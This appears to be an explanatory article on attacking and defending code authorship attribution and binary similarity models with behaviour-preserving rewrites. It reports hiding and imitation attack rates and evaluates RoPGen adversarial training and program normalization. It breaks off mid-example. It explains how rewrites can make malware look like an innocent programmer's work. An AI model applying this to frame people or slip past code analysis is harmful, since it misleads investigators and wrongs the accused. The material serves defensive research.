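# Making code authorship and binary similarity models resistant to imitation

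## What do these models read in code, and how does imitation mislead them?

Code authorship attribution means choosing the author of a piece of code from a known set of candidates. Authorship verification is the narrower task of deciding whether one person who claims the code, or is accused of writing it, is its author. Both rely on style, the habits of naming, spacing and construction that differ between programmers who solve the same problem. Investigators would like to use these methods on malware, copyright disputes and ghostwritten coursework, while programmers who publish anonymously have reason to worry about them.

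A binary similarity model scores how alike two compiled functions are in what they do, which helps an analyst without the source code recognize a known library routine or vulnerability inside a program. It should respond to what the code does and ignore how it is written, while an authorship model should do the reverse. Both are vulnerable because they reduce a program to a list of numbers that a programmer can often change without changing the program's behaviour.

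### From habits to a name

Researchers sort style features into kinds, some much easier to fake than others. *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (Quiring, Maier and Rieck, 2019) describes layout, lexical and syntactic features. *Bridging Behavioral Biometrics and Source Code Stylometry* (Horváth, Pietriková and Spinellis, 2026), a survey of 47 studies, also defines semantic features.

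Layout is whatever a formatting tool can change, such as indentation, blank lines and the position of the brace in `if (x > 0) {`. It is weak evidence of authorship. When Quiring and colleagues trained a classifier on layout alone, it identified 27.5% of programmers correctly. That fell to 4.5% after they ran the test files through a standard formatter.

Lexical features count the words and symbols in code, including variable names. One programmer prints a result with `cout << ans;` and another with `printf("%d", ans);`, and over a few files their counts diverge. Renaming a variable is easy, but changing its data type, such as `int`, takes more care because every use of the variable has to be consistent with the new type.

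Syntactic features come from the abstract syntax tree, the tree of nested constructs (loops, conditions, assignments, calls) that a compiler builds from the source. `return x > 0 ? x : -x;` and `if (x > 0) return x; else return -x;` compute the same value but give different trees. A model can count the nodes of each type, measure their depth, or count pairs of adjacent nodes.

Semantic features reflect design choices behind the syntax, such as which algorithm or data structure to use. To find a duplicate in a list, one programmer declares `set<int> seen;` while another calls `sort(v.begin(), v.end());` and compares adjacent elements. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) describes graphs of control flow and data dependence as a way to capture such choices, and as resilient to obfuscation (rewriting that makes code harder to analyse) that changes only surface syntax.

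Getting from features to a name is then a matter of arithmetic. A feature map $\phi$ turns a program $x$ into a vector $\phi(x)$. From the vectors of files of known authorship, a classifier learns to give each candidate $y$ a score $g_y(x)$, and its answer is the candidate with the highest score:

$$f(x) = \arg\max_{y} g_y(x)$$

A rule like this always names somebody, even when the true author is not among the candidates.

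### Three attribution models

In *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry*, Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues (2015) built the model that Quiring's group still treated as the state of the art four years later. For 250 authors with nine files each, it extracts close to 120,000 layout, lexical and syntactic features, then keeps only those that reduce uncertainty about the author. Of the 928 most important features, 44% were syntactic and 1% were layout.

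The classifier is a random forest of 300 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the feature values to pick one author, and the forest chooses the author picked by the most trees. With 250 contestants who had all solved the same nine problems, the forest was right for about 95% of files. With 1,600 contestants, it was right for 92.83% (the paper's abstract says 94%). Syntactic features contributed most to accuracy. In a test on 62 programmers, accuracy was 96.06% with syntactic features alone, 97.67% with all features, and 88.89% with all features except the syntactic ones.

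The share of trees that vote for a candidate also serves as a confidence score, so an analyst can decline to name anyone when the share is low. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues tested the forest on 420 files by 30 programmers who were outside the candidate set and were not trying to imitate anyone in it. No candidate received more than 14.7% of the votes for any file, so a threshold of 15% would have rejected all 420.

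The second model, DL-CAIS, does not use the syntax tree. In *Large-Scale and Language-Oblivious Code Authorship Identification* (2018), Abuhamad, AbuHmed and colleagues count single words and two- and three-word sequences, then weight the counts with a standard scheme called TF-IDF. The weight of a term $t$ in a file is its frequency there multiplied by $\log(|D|/DF(t)) + 1$, where $|D|$ is the number of files and $DF(t)$ is the number that contain $t$. Terms that appear in fewer files therefore get more weight. The ordinary printing command `cout` became a strong cue because only a small number of the contestants used it.

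A recurrent neural network, designed for sequences, then compresses the 2,500 selected weights into 800 numbers. These numbers form an embedding, a list that a model produces for a piece of code so that it can be compared with others by distance or angle. A random forest of 300 trees then classifies the embedding. The forest improves accuracy, since the network alone reached only 86.2% on 1,000 programmers, while the combination reached 92.3% on 8,903 programmers with seven files each.

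*Authorship Attribution of Source Code* (Bogomolov, Kovalenko and colleagues, 2020) presents PbNN, a path-based neural network that returns to the syntax tree but takes longer pieces of it. Each path runs from one leaf of the tree up to a shared ancestor and down to another leaf, and the model stores it with the words at its two ends. For a function `square` with an argument `x`, one such item is `square`, the route through the declaration, and `x`. A network adapted from code2vec, an earlier model that predicts method names, combines an unordered collection of these items into one vector and gives each known developer a probability. The method applies to any language with a syntax tree, but it needs many examples. Its accuracy was 97.9% on 40 Java authors with 11 to 712 files each and 79.3% on 1,600 C++ authors with nine each.

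### Contest code and real code

Many of these percentages come from Google Code Jam, a programming contest that Google ran annually from 2008. Horváth and colleagues count it in 25 of their 47 studies. Caliskan-Islam's group chose the contest because everybody in it solves the same problems. If Alice writes a project's network code and Bob writes its user interface, a model can tell them apart by topic without learning anything about style.

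Quiring's group assembled a version with 1,632 C++ files, one from each of 204 authors for each of eight shared problems. They trained on seven problems and tested on the eighth, in rotation. The contest also supplies test inputs, so a researcher can check that a rewritten program still gives the same output.

In most other ways, contest code is easier to attribute than code from real repositories. One person writes each file, in one language, with no style guide and no reviewer. *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (Dipongkor, Yao and Moran, 2025) adds that the usual datasets hold fairly long samples in similar numbers per author. Working projects mix languages, yield short snippets, and have some contributors who write whole modules and others who write a few lines. Shared conventions also reduce the differences between people's code. Bogomolov and colleagues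 found that a model that told 40 authors apart with 98% accuracy in one setting reached 22% for 21 developers in a more realistic one. Clean accuracy (accuracy on code that nobody has manipulated) on Code Jam is therefore an unreliable guide to accuracy in practice, even before anyone attacks the model.

### Compiled code

A binary similarity model has less information to use, because compilation removes variable names and optimization may alter a program's structure, as *When Coding Style Survives Compilation* (2015) points out. A disassembler first turns the raw bytes of a compiled function into readable processor instructions. The model then maps those instructions to an embedding, in some designs also using the graph of jumps between them. It compares the embeddings of two functions and returns a score, which Capozzi, D'Elia and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks against Binary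 Similarity Systems*, write as $sim(f_1, f_2)$, a number between 0 and 1. Two functions compiled from the same source should score high even when different compilers produce very different instructions.

An analyst acts on the score by setting a threshold. A false negative is a pair of functions that do the same thing but score below the threshold. For example, a search may miss a vulnerable routine because an unfamiliar compiler produced it. A false positive is a pair that do different things but score above the threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

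### Hiding and imitation

An attacker can also cause these errors on purpose. In a hiding attack ("untargeted" in the literature), the attacker rewrites code so that the model no longer identifies its true author or finds its true match. In an imitation attack ("targeted"), the attacker rewrites it so that the model assigns it to a chosen author or matches it to a chosen function. Against a similarity model, hiding produces a false negative and imitation produces a false positive. Capozzi and colleagues give the example of a malicious firmware function that scores as similar to a harmless, white-listed one. Against an authorship model, imitation is harder than hiding, which succeeds if the model picks any wrong author. Imitation also does more damage, because it can lead the model to attribute malware to an innocent programmer.

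Either attack relies on semantics-preserving transformations, rewrites that change the text or instructions of a program but not its behaviour. Suppose an author habitually writes loops like this:

```cpp
int i = 0;
while (i < n)
    total += price[i++];
```

A rewritten version might be:

```cpp
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
    total += price[i];
}
```

The sum is the same, provided that nothing later in the program uses `i`. The `while` habit no longer appears in the word counts or the syntax tree. The names `total` and `price` and the decision to add up the prices in a loop remain.

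Attackers can choose among such rewrites in two broad ways. A search-based attack repeatedly queries the model, or a stand-in for it, and keeps the rewrites that change its output. A profile-based attack uses samples of another author's code to measure and copy that author's habits, without querying the model.

Attack success rate is the share of rewritten programs on which the attacker gets the result they want. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model answers correctly no matter which permitted rewrite the attacker chooses. Nobody can try every rewrite, so researchers estimate robust accuracy by measuring accuracy under one attack. This estimate tends to be too high, since a better attack would lower it.

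### What the attacks achieved

People had already shown that they could forge a colleague's style by hand. Quiring and colleagues automated this with a search-based attack and tested it on their own re-implementations of the 2015 random forest and of DL-CAIS, which correctly attributed 90.4% and 88.4% of unmodified files. The attack hid the author of 99.2% and 99.1% of those correctly attributed files, reducing accuracy to about 1% (for the random forest, 0.904 × 0.008, or roughly 0.7%).

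Most of the rewrites that successfully hid the author changed fewer than five lines, in files that averaged 74 lines. Against the random forest, these edits typically altered half of the features. Because the features are tightly correlated and the TF-IDF weighting spreads one small edit over many of them, a large feature set gave much less protection than its size suggests.

Imitation succeeded less often, but still in most attempts. The test covered all 380 ordered pairs among 20 randomly drawn programmers. The attack succeeded in 77.3% of attempts against the random forest and 81.3% against DL-CAIS when it had two outside samples of the target's code, and in 71.2% and 69.1% without them. Two of the 20 were noticeably hard to imitate against the random forest, though 68% and 79% of the others, respectively, could still pass for them on at least one problem.

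Keeping the model private helped only partly. In a further test, the attack never queried the real random forest and instead used a substitute trained on separate files by the same authors. Even so, 52% of the imitations fooled the real model, down from 77.3%. Secrecy doesn't explain the whole drop, because both models had fewer training files here, which also made imitation harder.

All the rewritten programs produced the same output as the originals on the contest's test inputs. Fifteen people, from undergraduates to professionals, tried to tell original files from modified ones and were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The group was small, and nobody asked the participants whether a forged file looked like the victim's work, which is the question that would matter in an accusation.

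Two models are a small sample for judging a whole field. *SHIELD* (Abuhamad, Jung and colleagues, 2023) tested six: DL-CAIS, the 2015 random forest and four convolutional networks, all on code by 200 Code Jam programmers. The attack leaves the original lines in place, adds code that never runs, and obfuscates the added code with an off-the-shelf tool. The journal version, *SHIELD* (2025), gives the same headline figures as the preprint. Hiding the author succeeded more than 98.5% of the time, and imitation succeeded between 66% and 88% of the time, depending on the attribution method and on what the attacker knew.

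That makes it hard to blame the result on one unlucky choice of classifier. The *SHIELD* figures apply best where software attributes the code and no person reads it, because obfuscated code is conspicuous to a reader. Quiring's group had ruled out both obfuscation and junk code for that reason.

Quiring and colleagues concluded that features compilers routinely manipulate, such as syntax and control flow, are not a reliable basis for attribution. They suggested looking for stylistic patterns so closely tied to what a program does that they are inherently hard to change, or making the search for a model's weak spots part of its training.

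## Does training on imitated code teach a model to resist imitation?

Adversarial training makes the search for a model's weak spots part of its training. The trainer rewrites a program by Alice so that the model attributes it to Bob, then adds the rewritten program to the training set under Alice's name. A model that sees enough of these programs should stop relying on whatever the rewriting changed. In *RoPGen*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) say they were the first to apply adversarial training to authorship attribution. Their training method, also called RoPGen, cut the success rate of one kind of imitation from 43.9% to 3.4% but made almost no difference against another kind.

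### Training against the worst rewrite

For models of source code, Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, wrote the aim of adversarial training as two nested problems:

$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{q \in \mathcal{Q}^k} L(w, q(x), y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a program, $y$ is the right answer for it, and $w$ is the model's weights. The loss $L$ grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer. The set $\mathcal{Q}^k$ contains every sequence of $k$ permitted rewrites, including every choice of detail, such as which new name a variable gets. For the inner maximum, the attacker picks the sequence that raises the loss on $x$ the most. For the outer minimum, the trainer chooses the weights that make the average of these worst-case losses as low as possible.

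With images, the attacker can use calculus to get close to the maximum loss, because pixels can change slightly and the gradient gives the direction of change that increases the loss most. Code can't be changed gradually. A variable can't be slightly renamed, and a `while` loop can't be turned 10% of the way into a `for` loop, so the attacker has to try whole rewrites. Ramakrishnan's group used eight kinds of rewrite, which gives about 32,000 sequences of five. Renaming the $n$ arguments of a function adds roughly $V^n$ options, where $V$ is the number of available words, which is in the thousands. The group proved that finding the worst sequence is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory and unlimited time.

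A separate program also has to edit each candidate's syntax tree and convert the result back into the model's input format. When Li's group ran Quiring and colleagues' search-based attack against DL-CAIS, the recurrent-network model, producing each rewritten program took an average of 2,417 seconds, or about 40 minutes. A training split of the Code Jam C++ set has 1,428 files. Finding one worst-case version of each file would take about 40 days if the searches ran one after another, and the formula requires new versions whenever the weights change.

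Researchers therefore replace the inner maximum with something that takes less computation. Ramakrishnan and colleagues prepared "sketches" in advance, which are rewritten programs with a blank where a name should go. During training they only had to fill the blank, which they could do using a gradient. They also trained against single rewrites, hoping that the resistance would extend to longer sequences, and it largely did. Their networks predicted a method's name from its body, and an F1 score out of 100 measured how well the predicted words matched the real ones. On one Java dataset, an attack with five rewrites cut an ordinary network's score from 32.3 to 9.8, while the adversarially trained network's score fell from 37.8 to 29.7.

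Training on rewrites chosen to be harmful also helped more than training on random ones. Under an attack with a single rewrite, the ordinary network scored 17.2. Adding one randomly rewritten copy of each program to its training set raised that to 21.4, while adversarial training raised it to 32.8. A second network, which takes paths through the syntax tree as input, as PbNN does, gained less (from 19.6 to 27.5), perhaps because one rewrite alters several paths at once. But the sequences of five were built from the same eight kinds of rewrite used in training, so the experiment did not test resistance to new kinds.

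Another shortcut is to perturb the program's embedding instead of its code, since gradients can be used there. *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension* (2022) calls the results virtual examples because the perturbed embeddings need not correspond to any actual program. In *Mutual Learning-Based Framework for Enhancing Robustness of Code Models via Adversarial Training*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) train one network with random noise added to the embeddings of variable names and a twin network on clean code, with each learning partly from the other. They chose this method because they think generated examples often fail to cover the variation in real code.

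*Adversarial Robustness for Code* (Bielik and Vechev, 2020) requires every rewrite to preserve the label, meaning the right answer for the task. If the task is to find a bug, a rewrite that preserves behaviour normally meets that condition. Authorship, however, is a fact about a program's history, and the model's only evidence for it is the style that the rewrite changes. A perfect version of Alice's program in Bob's style would look exactly like Bob's own code, so labelling it "Alice" would contradict the labels on Bob's genuine files. Training on imitated code can therefore help an authorship model only if the rewriting leaves some of Alice's habits in place.

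### How RoPGen trains a network

Li's group started from a list of 23 coding habits that a tool can change automatically in C, C++ or Java programs. They left out layout, because any formatter alters it, and habits too rare to be worth copying. They also left out habits that a tool cannot change without affecting the program's behaviour, reasoning that an attacker would not exploit them. A person rewriting code by hand might well manage to change some of these, so the list covers only what an automated imitator could do.

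| Level | Number of habits | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Words and symbols | 5 | `myCount` or `my_count`; names of temporary variables; `arr[i]` or `*(arr+i)` |
| Statements | 14 | where a variable is declared; `i=i+1` or `i+=1`; `cout` or `printf`; which header files appear |
| Blocks | 3 | `for` or `while`; `if`–`else` or `switch`; `if (a && b)` or one `if` inside another |
| Functions | 1 | depth of nesting, or number of lines |

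Sixteen of these have only a few possible values. The other seven, such as variable names, have a practically unlimited number, and a model needs more examples to learn to ignore them.

Alongside the defense, Li's group introduced a profile-based attack that uses the same list. The attack takes only about 1.5 seconds per program because it doesn't query a model. This speed makes the defense practical, since the trainer can run the attack on a large scale.

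RoPGen's first step is to train the model on imitated code. Suppose Alice writes `while` loops and prints with `cout`, while Bob writes `for` loops and prints with `printf`. RoPGen converts Alice's program to Bob's habits and adds the result to the training set, still labeled as Alice's. It repeats this with the habits of every other candidate author. Because Alice's label now appears on code with every candidate's loops and printing commands, those habits no longer help the network recognize her, and it has to rely on features that the conversion didn't change.

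The original programs also stay in the training set, which matters because training on attacked examples alone can harm performance. In a later experiment on code retrieval, reported in *Vulnerable Code Search* (2026), a model resisted attack after training only on attacked examples, but its retrieval scores fell to less than half their previous level. Training on a mixture of clean and attacked examples kept most of the retrieval performance and some of the resistance.

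In the second step, the trainer makes smaller changes. If search-based attacks on the undefended model are available, the trainer records the sequence of rewrites each attack used and applies it to every training program. Otherwise, the trainer changes one coding habit at a time. As before, each changed program keeps its true author's name.

The third step concerns the network itself. In each round of training, RoPGen picks several sub-networks, each consisting of the first part of every layer. With a layer of 100 nodes and a width of 0.8, a sub-network uses nodes 1 to 80 and ignores the rest. For DL-CAIS on Code Jam C++, Li's group used three sub-networks, none narrower than 0.8. The full network reads the originals and the imitations, while the sub-networks read the programs with smaller changes. The loss adds up their mistakes:

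$$L_{RoPGen} = l\big(\mathcal{N}(\theta, u), v\big) + \sum_{j=1}^{n} l\big(\mathcal{N}(\theta_{w_j}, u'), v'\big)$$

The first term is the full network's penalty for misattributing a program $u$ whose true author is $v$. The sum is the penalty for each of the $n$ sub-networks on a slightly changed program $u'$ by author $v'$. Here $\theta$ is all the weights, and $\theta_{w_j}$ is those of the $j$-th sub-network. Because the sub-networks share the full network's weights, a correction to one applies to all of them. The network then can't rely on a few nodes at the end of a layer to recognize an author, because the sub-networks don't have those nodes.

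This formula has no inner maximum. RoPGen fixes its imitations and small changes before training starts and does not search for new weak spots as the weights change. It is adversarial training in the broad sense, because it trains on manipulated examples with true labels, but it omits the worst case that the min-max formula requires.

### Results against two kinds of attack

Li's group trained DL-CAIS and PbNN with and without RoPGen on four datasets. One was the Code Jam C++ set from Quiring's group, with 204 authors. The others were Java from Code Jam (74 authors), Java from GitHub (40 authors) and C from GitHub (67 authors). The attacks covered 20 randomly chosen authors in each dataset. As in the design of Quiring's group, the imitation attacks tested every pair of authors and used two outside samples of the target's code.

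The search-based attack ran only on C and C++ because the tool does not handle Java. Li's group allowed it at most three rewrites per program so that the original author's main style would survive. That limit is severe, since imitation attacks on DL-CAIS succeeded 22.2% of the time, compared with 81.3% in the uncapped test by Quiring's group.

The table gives attack success rates in percent, before and after RoPGen.

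| Model and dataset | Profile-based imitation | Profile-based hiding | Search-based imitation | Search-based hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL-CAIS, Code Jam C++ | 43.9 → 3.4 | 94.8 → 15.0 | 22.2 → 19.4 | 87.7 → 58.3 |
| DL-CAIS, GitHub C | 24.3 → 1.3 | 75.0 → 12.4 | 18.2 → 3.7 | 15.7 → 9.0 |
| DL-CAIS, Code Jam Java | 17.7 → 0.7 | 66.3 → 10.9 | – | – |
| DL-CAIS, GitHub Java | 45.1 → 0.3 | 45.0 → 4.2 | – | – |
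| PbNN, Code Jam C++ | 36.8 → 6.3 | 95.0 → 35.0 | 9.7 → 5.1 | 81.3 → 60.0 |
| PbNN, GitHub C | 18.4 → 7.2 | 42.7 → 11.6 | 9.4 → 1.8 | 53.7 → 23.5 |
| PbNN, Code Jam Java | 21.0 → 0.6 | 60.3 → 25.0 | – | – |
| PbNN, GitHub Java | 74.6 → 18.0 | 64.5 → 25.7 | – | – |

RoPGen lowered the attack success rate in every test, and by a large amount in most tests of the profile-based attack. The paper reports average drops of 22.8 percentage points for imitation and 41.0 for hiding. Each average covers twelve tests, eight of which used the profile-based attack, and the drops were smaller on average for the search-based attack. Imitation success fell by 30.5 points with the profile-based attack and 7.4 with the search-based one. For hiding, the drops were 50.5 and 21.9 points.

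Even the weaker results can be worth having. DL-CAIS with RoPGen correctly attributed 92.1% of unmodified Code Jam C++ files. If search-based hiding succeeds on 58.3% of those, the model still correctly attributes roughly 38% of all files. That is poor for an analyst, but better than the rate of about 11% without the defense, which is too low to be useful.

The defense makes training slower. On Code Jam C++, PbNN took 65.5 seconds to train without RoPGen and 5,876 seconds (about an hour and forty minutes) with it, roughly 90 times as long. The time to attribute a file rose from 0.010 to 0.012 seconds. Li's group argue that this is practical because models don't need to be trained often, which seems reasonable for a training time under two hours.

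The computation grows quickly with the number of candidates, however, since each author's files have to be rewritten to imitate every other author. For 204 authors with seven training files each, a complete set would be about 290,000 programs. Generating them one at a time, at 1.5 seconds each, would take five days. The reported time must therefore reflect fewer authors, parallel generation, or a measurement that leaves out some of the generation. RoPGen lets the trainer restrict the imitations to chosen authors, but an investigator who adds a suspect has to generate new imitations and train again.

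### Does the resistance carry over to other attacks?

The gains are largest against the attack that supplied the training data, but this could be a coincidence if profile-based imitation is easier to defend against by any method. Li's group ran two further experiments that help distinguish these explanations. They removed parts of RoPGen in one and compared it with simpler training methods in the other. The table below combines the results for DL-CAIS on Code Jam C++, again as attack success rates in percent.

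| What the trainer used | Profile-based imitation | Profile-based hiding | Search-based imitation | Search-based hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 43.9 | 94.8 | 22.2 | 87.7 |
| Profile-based imitations only | 3.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 80.6 |
| Search-based examples only | 45.7 | 100.0 | 20.4 | 61.4 |
| Profile-based imitations and search-based examples | 5.1 | 15.8 | 25.4 | 63.5 |
| Small changes and sub-networks, no imitations | 25.0 | 65.0 | 27.0 | 61.3 |
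| Imitations and small changes, no sub-networks | 3.8 | 15.4 | 21.3 | 62.7 |
| PGD, one habit at a time | 24.2 | 94.2 | 20.6 | 81.7 |
| All of RoPGen | 3.4 | 15.0 | 19.4 | 58.3 |

Each type of training data protected mainly against the attack that produced it. Training on profile-based imitations alone produced essentially all of the protection against the profile-based attack. It did little against search-based hiding, and search-based imitation succeeded slightly more often than with no defense. Training on search-based examples alone cut the success rate of search-based hiding by 26 points, but profile-based hiding succeeded every time.

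The sub-networks contributed little here, since removing them raised the four attack success rates by 0.4 to 4.4 points. On Code Jam C++, RoPGen's lead over plain training on both types of example is between 0.8 and 6 points, although Li's group concludes that it substantially outperforms the other training methods. On GitHub C, its lead is wider for hiding, at 15.5 points against the profile-based attack and 9.5 against the search-based one.

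Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a standard way to approximate the min-max problem for images. The search space for code was so large that Li's group let PGD change only one habit at a time. The PGD results in the table therefore come from a much weaker method than the formula describes, and though disappointing, they are not a fair test of full adversarial training.

RoPGen's second training step had replayed the search-based attack's rewrites, so unfamiliarity can't fully explain the weak results against that attack. I suspect the results differ because the attacks choose what to change in different ways.

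Given Alice's program and Bob's samples, the profile-based attack changes the same kinds of habit in the same direction every time, and a network can learn to ignore those changes. The search-based attack keeps trying changes until something works on the model it is attacking. The examples in RoPGen's training set are records of what worked on the undefended model, and a new search can look for changes that still work after training.

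Results with more rewrites fit this explanation. Li's group tested limits of one, three and five rewrites on DL-CAIS with Code Jam C++. With five, search-based imitation succeeded 38.8% of the time without RoPGen and 37.7% with it. The test had only 20 authors, so a gap of one point could be chance. At the same limit, the success rate for hiding fell from 90.5% to 66.6%, so the training made it harder to disguise code as any other author's, but it hardly affected attackers who searched for a way to imitate a specific author.

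The GitHub C results are good evidence for Li's group. RoPGen cut the success rate of search-based imitation from 18.2% to 3.7% against DL-CAIS, and from 9.4% to 1.8% against PbNN. Some protection also carried over from one attack to the other in the comparison with simpler methods. Training DL-CAIS on search-based examples alone left the success rate of search-based imitation at 16.5%, and adding profile-based imitations lowered it to 4.2%. On Code Jam C++, the same addition made the results slightly worse.

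One possible reason is that the GitHub set has about 31 files per author instead of eight, and that its authors worked on different projects. A network that learns to ignore loops and variable names has more evidence left to use there, some of it probably about subject matter rather than style. Before the defense, search-based imitation of DL-CAIS on GitHub C succeeded more often (18.2%) than search-based hiding (15.7%), which is a little odd because every successful imitation also hides the real author. The imitation rate is calculated over all test programs and the hiding rate only over correctly attributed ones, which may account for part of the gap.

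An attacker who wants to disguise thousands of files is less of a threat if each program takes 40 minutes and repeated access to the model than if it takes 1.5 seconds and no access. But someone who wants to frame one programmer for one piece of malware can easily spare 40 minutes. A defender can always add examples of a new attack to the training set, but only after finding out about the attack.

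### Tests since 2022

The best outside evidence for RoPGen comes from *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2026), which used it as a baseline for a competing defense. The paper applied both defenses to CodeBERT, a pretrained language model for code, and tested them against three attacks that were not used in designing RoPGen. Two of the attacks rename variables, and the third also changes the structure of the code. In defect detection, RoPGen cut the average attack success rate from 42.43% to 21.77%, with similar results across the three attacks.

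In clone detection, the task of deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing, the attack success rates fell from 8.71%, 17.73% and 38.10% to 2.19%, 3.92% and 10.51%. The last three average 5.54%, not the 3.52% printed in the paper. Han's group had no reason to favor a rival, so these results count against the view that RoPGen resists only its own attack.

These results don't settle the matter for authorship. A defect detector can ignore style completely, while an authorship model has to ignore the forged part of a style and still recognize the rest. Both of Han's tasks also have only two possible answers, so they can't separately test attacks that push the model towards one chosen answer among many. The rival defense did better, at 9.74% on defects, and needs no training. It makes many copies of a program with randomly altered variable names and takes a majority vote of the model's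 answers. Han and colleagues report that on clone detection this saved up to 95 hours of preparation compared with RoPGen, though each prediction takes about a second instead of a hundredth of one.

Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* that models fine-tuned on examples from one attack were also better at resisting examples from others. But they measured this on examples prepared beforehand, which can't show what happens when the attacker searches for new examples after the retraining. RoPGen was weakest against that kind of renewed search.

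Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness of Code Authorship Attribution through Expert Feature Knowledge*, wrote that no existing authorship attribution method could handle such attacks effectively. They had an interest in saying so because they were introducing their own method, but Li's results against search-based imitation on Code Jam C++ support the claim. RoPGen's rewriting tool has also been used to test other models. For example, *I Can Find You in Seconds!* (2025) used it alongside the search-based attack to try to mislead general-purpose language models.

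A model can also be trained against impostors without any imitated code. *Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories* (Ravich and Fire, 2026) trains a model on more than 20 years of changes to the Linux kernel, so that changes by the same developer get similar embeddings and changes by different developers get dissimilar ones. For developers absent from the training data, the model scores a pair of changes by the same developer as more alike than a pair by different developers about 93% of the time. On average, most of the signal came from the message that accompanies a change, not from the code.

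Ravich and Fire then tested a detector built on this model by inserting one developer's changes into another's history. They also ran it on two real incidents, including a 2021 attack in which someone added a backdoor to the PHP language under trusted names. The detector ranked both forged changes in roughly the top 1% of the list for review. But the inserted changes came from developers writing in their own style, unaware that their work would be passed off as someone else's. The insertion test shows that the detector can catch an intruder who doesn't try to imitate the victim, which is an easier problem than the one RoPGen addressed.

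## What is gained by rewriting code into a standard form first?

RoPGen trains a network to ignore certain rewrites, but an attacker can still search for others that work. Normalization instead uses a tool to convert every program to one standard form before it reaches the model. If the tool turns all `for` loops into `while` loops, an attacker gains nothing by swapping one for the other.

Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues (2020), in *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization*, built an authorship defense on this idea and called it normalize-and-predict. The classifier learns only from normalized files, and any file that an analyst wants to attribute goes through the same normalizer $\mathcal{N}$ first. Given a training set $D$ of programs $x$ with authors $y$, training looks for the classifier $f$ with the smallest total loss on the normalized programs:

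$$\min_{f} \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \ell(f, \mathcal{N}(x), y)$$

The model normalizes a new file $x$ before classifying it, so its output is $f(\mathcal{N}(x))$. In a test on 204 authors, normalizing raised a recurrent network's accuracy under Quiring and colleagues' search-based attack from 0.9% to 71.5%. An attack that took the normalizer into account reduced accuracy to 49.9%.

### One answer per connected component

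The attacker in this theory is a relational adversary. A relation $\mathcal{R}$ is a set of pairs $(x, z)$, where each pair means that one permitted rewrite turns program $x$ into program $z$. The attacker can chain any number of rewrites, so from $x$ they can reach every program in the set

$$S(x) = \{\, z : x \to_{\mathcal{R}}^{*} z \,\}$$

where the star stands for any number of steps, including none. The definition doesn't limit how many edits the attacker makes or how different the result looks. A model is robust at $x$ if it gives the same answer for every program in $S(x)$, and robustly accurate if that answer is also the right author.

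The possible programs form a graph in which each program is a node and each permitted rewrite is an arrow from one program to another. If we ignore the direction of the arrows, the graph divides into connected components. A path links any two programs in the same component, and no arrow connects different components. Wang and colleagues show that a model is robust throughout a component exactly when it gives the same answer for every program in it.

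An attacker who starts inside a component can never leave it, so if the model's output is the same for every program in the component, no sequence of rewrites can change it. Conversely, suppose the model outputs "Alice" for one program in the component and "Bob" for another. Somewhere along the path between them, two neighboring programs must have different outputs. An arrow joins these neighbors in one direction or the other, so a single permitted rewrite changes the output, and the model isn't robust at the program where the arrow starts.

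A normalizer can therefore make any classifier robust by replacing each program with one fixed member of its component. This holds no matter how cleverly the attacker searches, even if the attacker knows everything about the model.

A normalizer that turned every program into the same file would also be robust, but useless, so the normalizer should merge as few programs as it can. Suppose the relation contained every rewrite that preserves behaviour. Two contestants whose programs behave identically would then be in the same component, however different their styles, and a robust model would have to attribute both programs to the same person. Authorship models should therefore be robust only to a restricted list of rewrites, and each addition to the list can lower the best achievable accuracy.

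Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues revised the theory in *Robust Learning against Relational Adversaries* (NeurIPS 2022). They noticed that a component can contain programs that no attacker could turn into each other. If an attacker can change $x$ into either $z_1$ or $z_2$, but can't change either one back or into the other, all three still belong to one component. The revised normalizer merges programs only within equivalence groups, which are sets where the attacker can rewrite every program into every other. They prove that this doesn't reduce the best robust accuracy that any model could reach. For rewrites that work in only one direction, they propose adversarial training on normalized code.

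### FastNorm

In principle, a normalizer could list every program in a component and always pick the same one, such as the first in alphabetical order. But a component can grow exponentially with the number of places the attacker can change. If a file has 20 such places with two possible forms each, it has $2^{20}$ versions, or about a million, even without renaming anything.

No algorithm can find exact normal forms for the complete set of behaviour-preserving rewrites. If one could, we could tell whether any two programs always behave alike by comparing their normal forms, and that problem is undecidable. Horlboge, Quiring and colleagues (2022) used the same argument in *I still know it's you! On Challenges in Anonymizing Source Code* to prove that no general method can make code anonymous against every possible attribution model.

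FastNorm, Wang and colleagues' normalizer, is an approximation that doesn't examine the whole component. It goes through a list of rewrites, applies any that would change the program, and repeats this until none would. Each rewrite works in only one direction. The attacker can turn a `for` loop into a `while` loop or the reverse, but FastNorm only turns `for` loops into `while` loops.

| What the attacker can vary | What FastNorm does |
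|---|---|
| `for` or `while` | Converts every `for` to `while` |
| `if (a && b)` or separate `if` statements | Splits conditions until each `if` tests one thing |
| Arrays and C-style strings, or their C++ equivalents | Uses the C++ `vector` and `string` |
| Size of number types | Widens integers to `long long` and `float` to `double` |
| `true` and `false`, or 1 and 0 | Uses integers |
| `printf` or `cout`, files or standard input and output | Uses the C++ commands with standard input and output |
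| Alternative names for types (`typedef`) | Deletes them and restores the original type |
| Unused functions and global variables | Deletes them |
| Braces around a single statement | Deletes them |

The group chose these directions by defining 16 syntactic features that the attack can change, such as the number of `for` loops or C-style input and output statements. The score $\lambda(x)$ is the sum of all 16 counts. FastNorm's list is meant to contain only rewrites that lower this score, and the ideal normal form is the lowest-scoring program in the component.

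Here is an example adapted from the paper. Alice writes:

```cpp
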